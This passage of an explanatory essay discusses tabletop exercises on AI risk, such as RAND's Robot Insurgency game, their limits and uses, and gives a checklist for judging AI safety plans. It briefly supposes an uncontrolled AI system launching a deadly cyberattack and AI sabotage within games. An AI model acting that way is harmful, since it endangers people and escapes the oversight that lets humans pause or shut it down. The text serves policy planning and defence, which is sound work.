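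Newer exercises have examined narrower questions. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 of them when it wrote *AI 2027*. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise (2025), players acting as senior US officials had to respond to a deadly cyberattack without knowing at first who or what was behind it. A sensible response to a foreign state could be a terrible response to an AI system that nobody controlled, so the exercise gave a practical reason to develop better ways of tracing attacks. The five scenarios that the Government Office for Science published in 2026 would be convenient settings for such games. For example, players could test a policy written for the Slow Burn scenario in the Take-Off scenario.

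An exercise cannot show how likely an outcome is. Even if nobody had started a war in 43 games, the true rate within the game could still be about 7%, and the real-world rate could be anything. The designers decide how fast AI improves and how often sabotage works, so the results may only reflect those assumptions. A player who agrees to pause loses no real money and faces no angry investors. People also have to play the AI systems, and they cannot show what a system much cleverer than people would do.

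Exercises are much better at finding practical faults, such as two officials who each think the other can order a shutdown. They can also test triggers. For example, organisers could give twenty groups the same worrying but inconclusive evidence about a model, and give ten of them a written rule for when to pause. If eight of the ten groups with the rule paused in time and only three of the others did, that would be a good reason to try the rule in a real company.

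### A checklist for judging a plan

These questions apply equally to a company's safety policy, a draft law or a treaty.

1. **Which pathway does it assume?** A good plan explains what its supporters will do if another pathway comes about.
2. **How much time does it need, and who provides it?** One reply to *The Checklist*, an earlier list of what AI safety work has to achieve, wants more than three years between AI that people can trust to take over their work and the need to build substantially superhuman AI. Companies that are weeks apart can't supply that without an agreement or a law.
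3. **What has to start now?** Secure buildings, trained inspectors and legal powers take longer to prepare than a crisis will allow.
4. **What happens if the least careful developer ignores it?** If the answer is that this developer wins, the plan needs enforcement or a defence.
5. **Who becomes more powerful, and who can stop them?** The people who gain power should not be the only ones who can remove the safeguards.
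6. **What evidence would change it?** Someone outside the organisation should collect that evidence, and a named person should have to act on it by a deadline.
7. **Could its supporters announce it?** This is Karnofsky's test of whether a plan is cooperation-compatible.
8. **Has an opponent tried to break it?** People who want a plan to succeed tend to play its enemies too gently.
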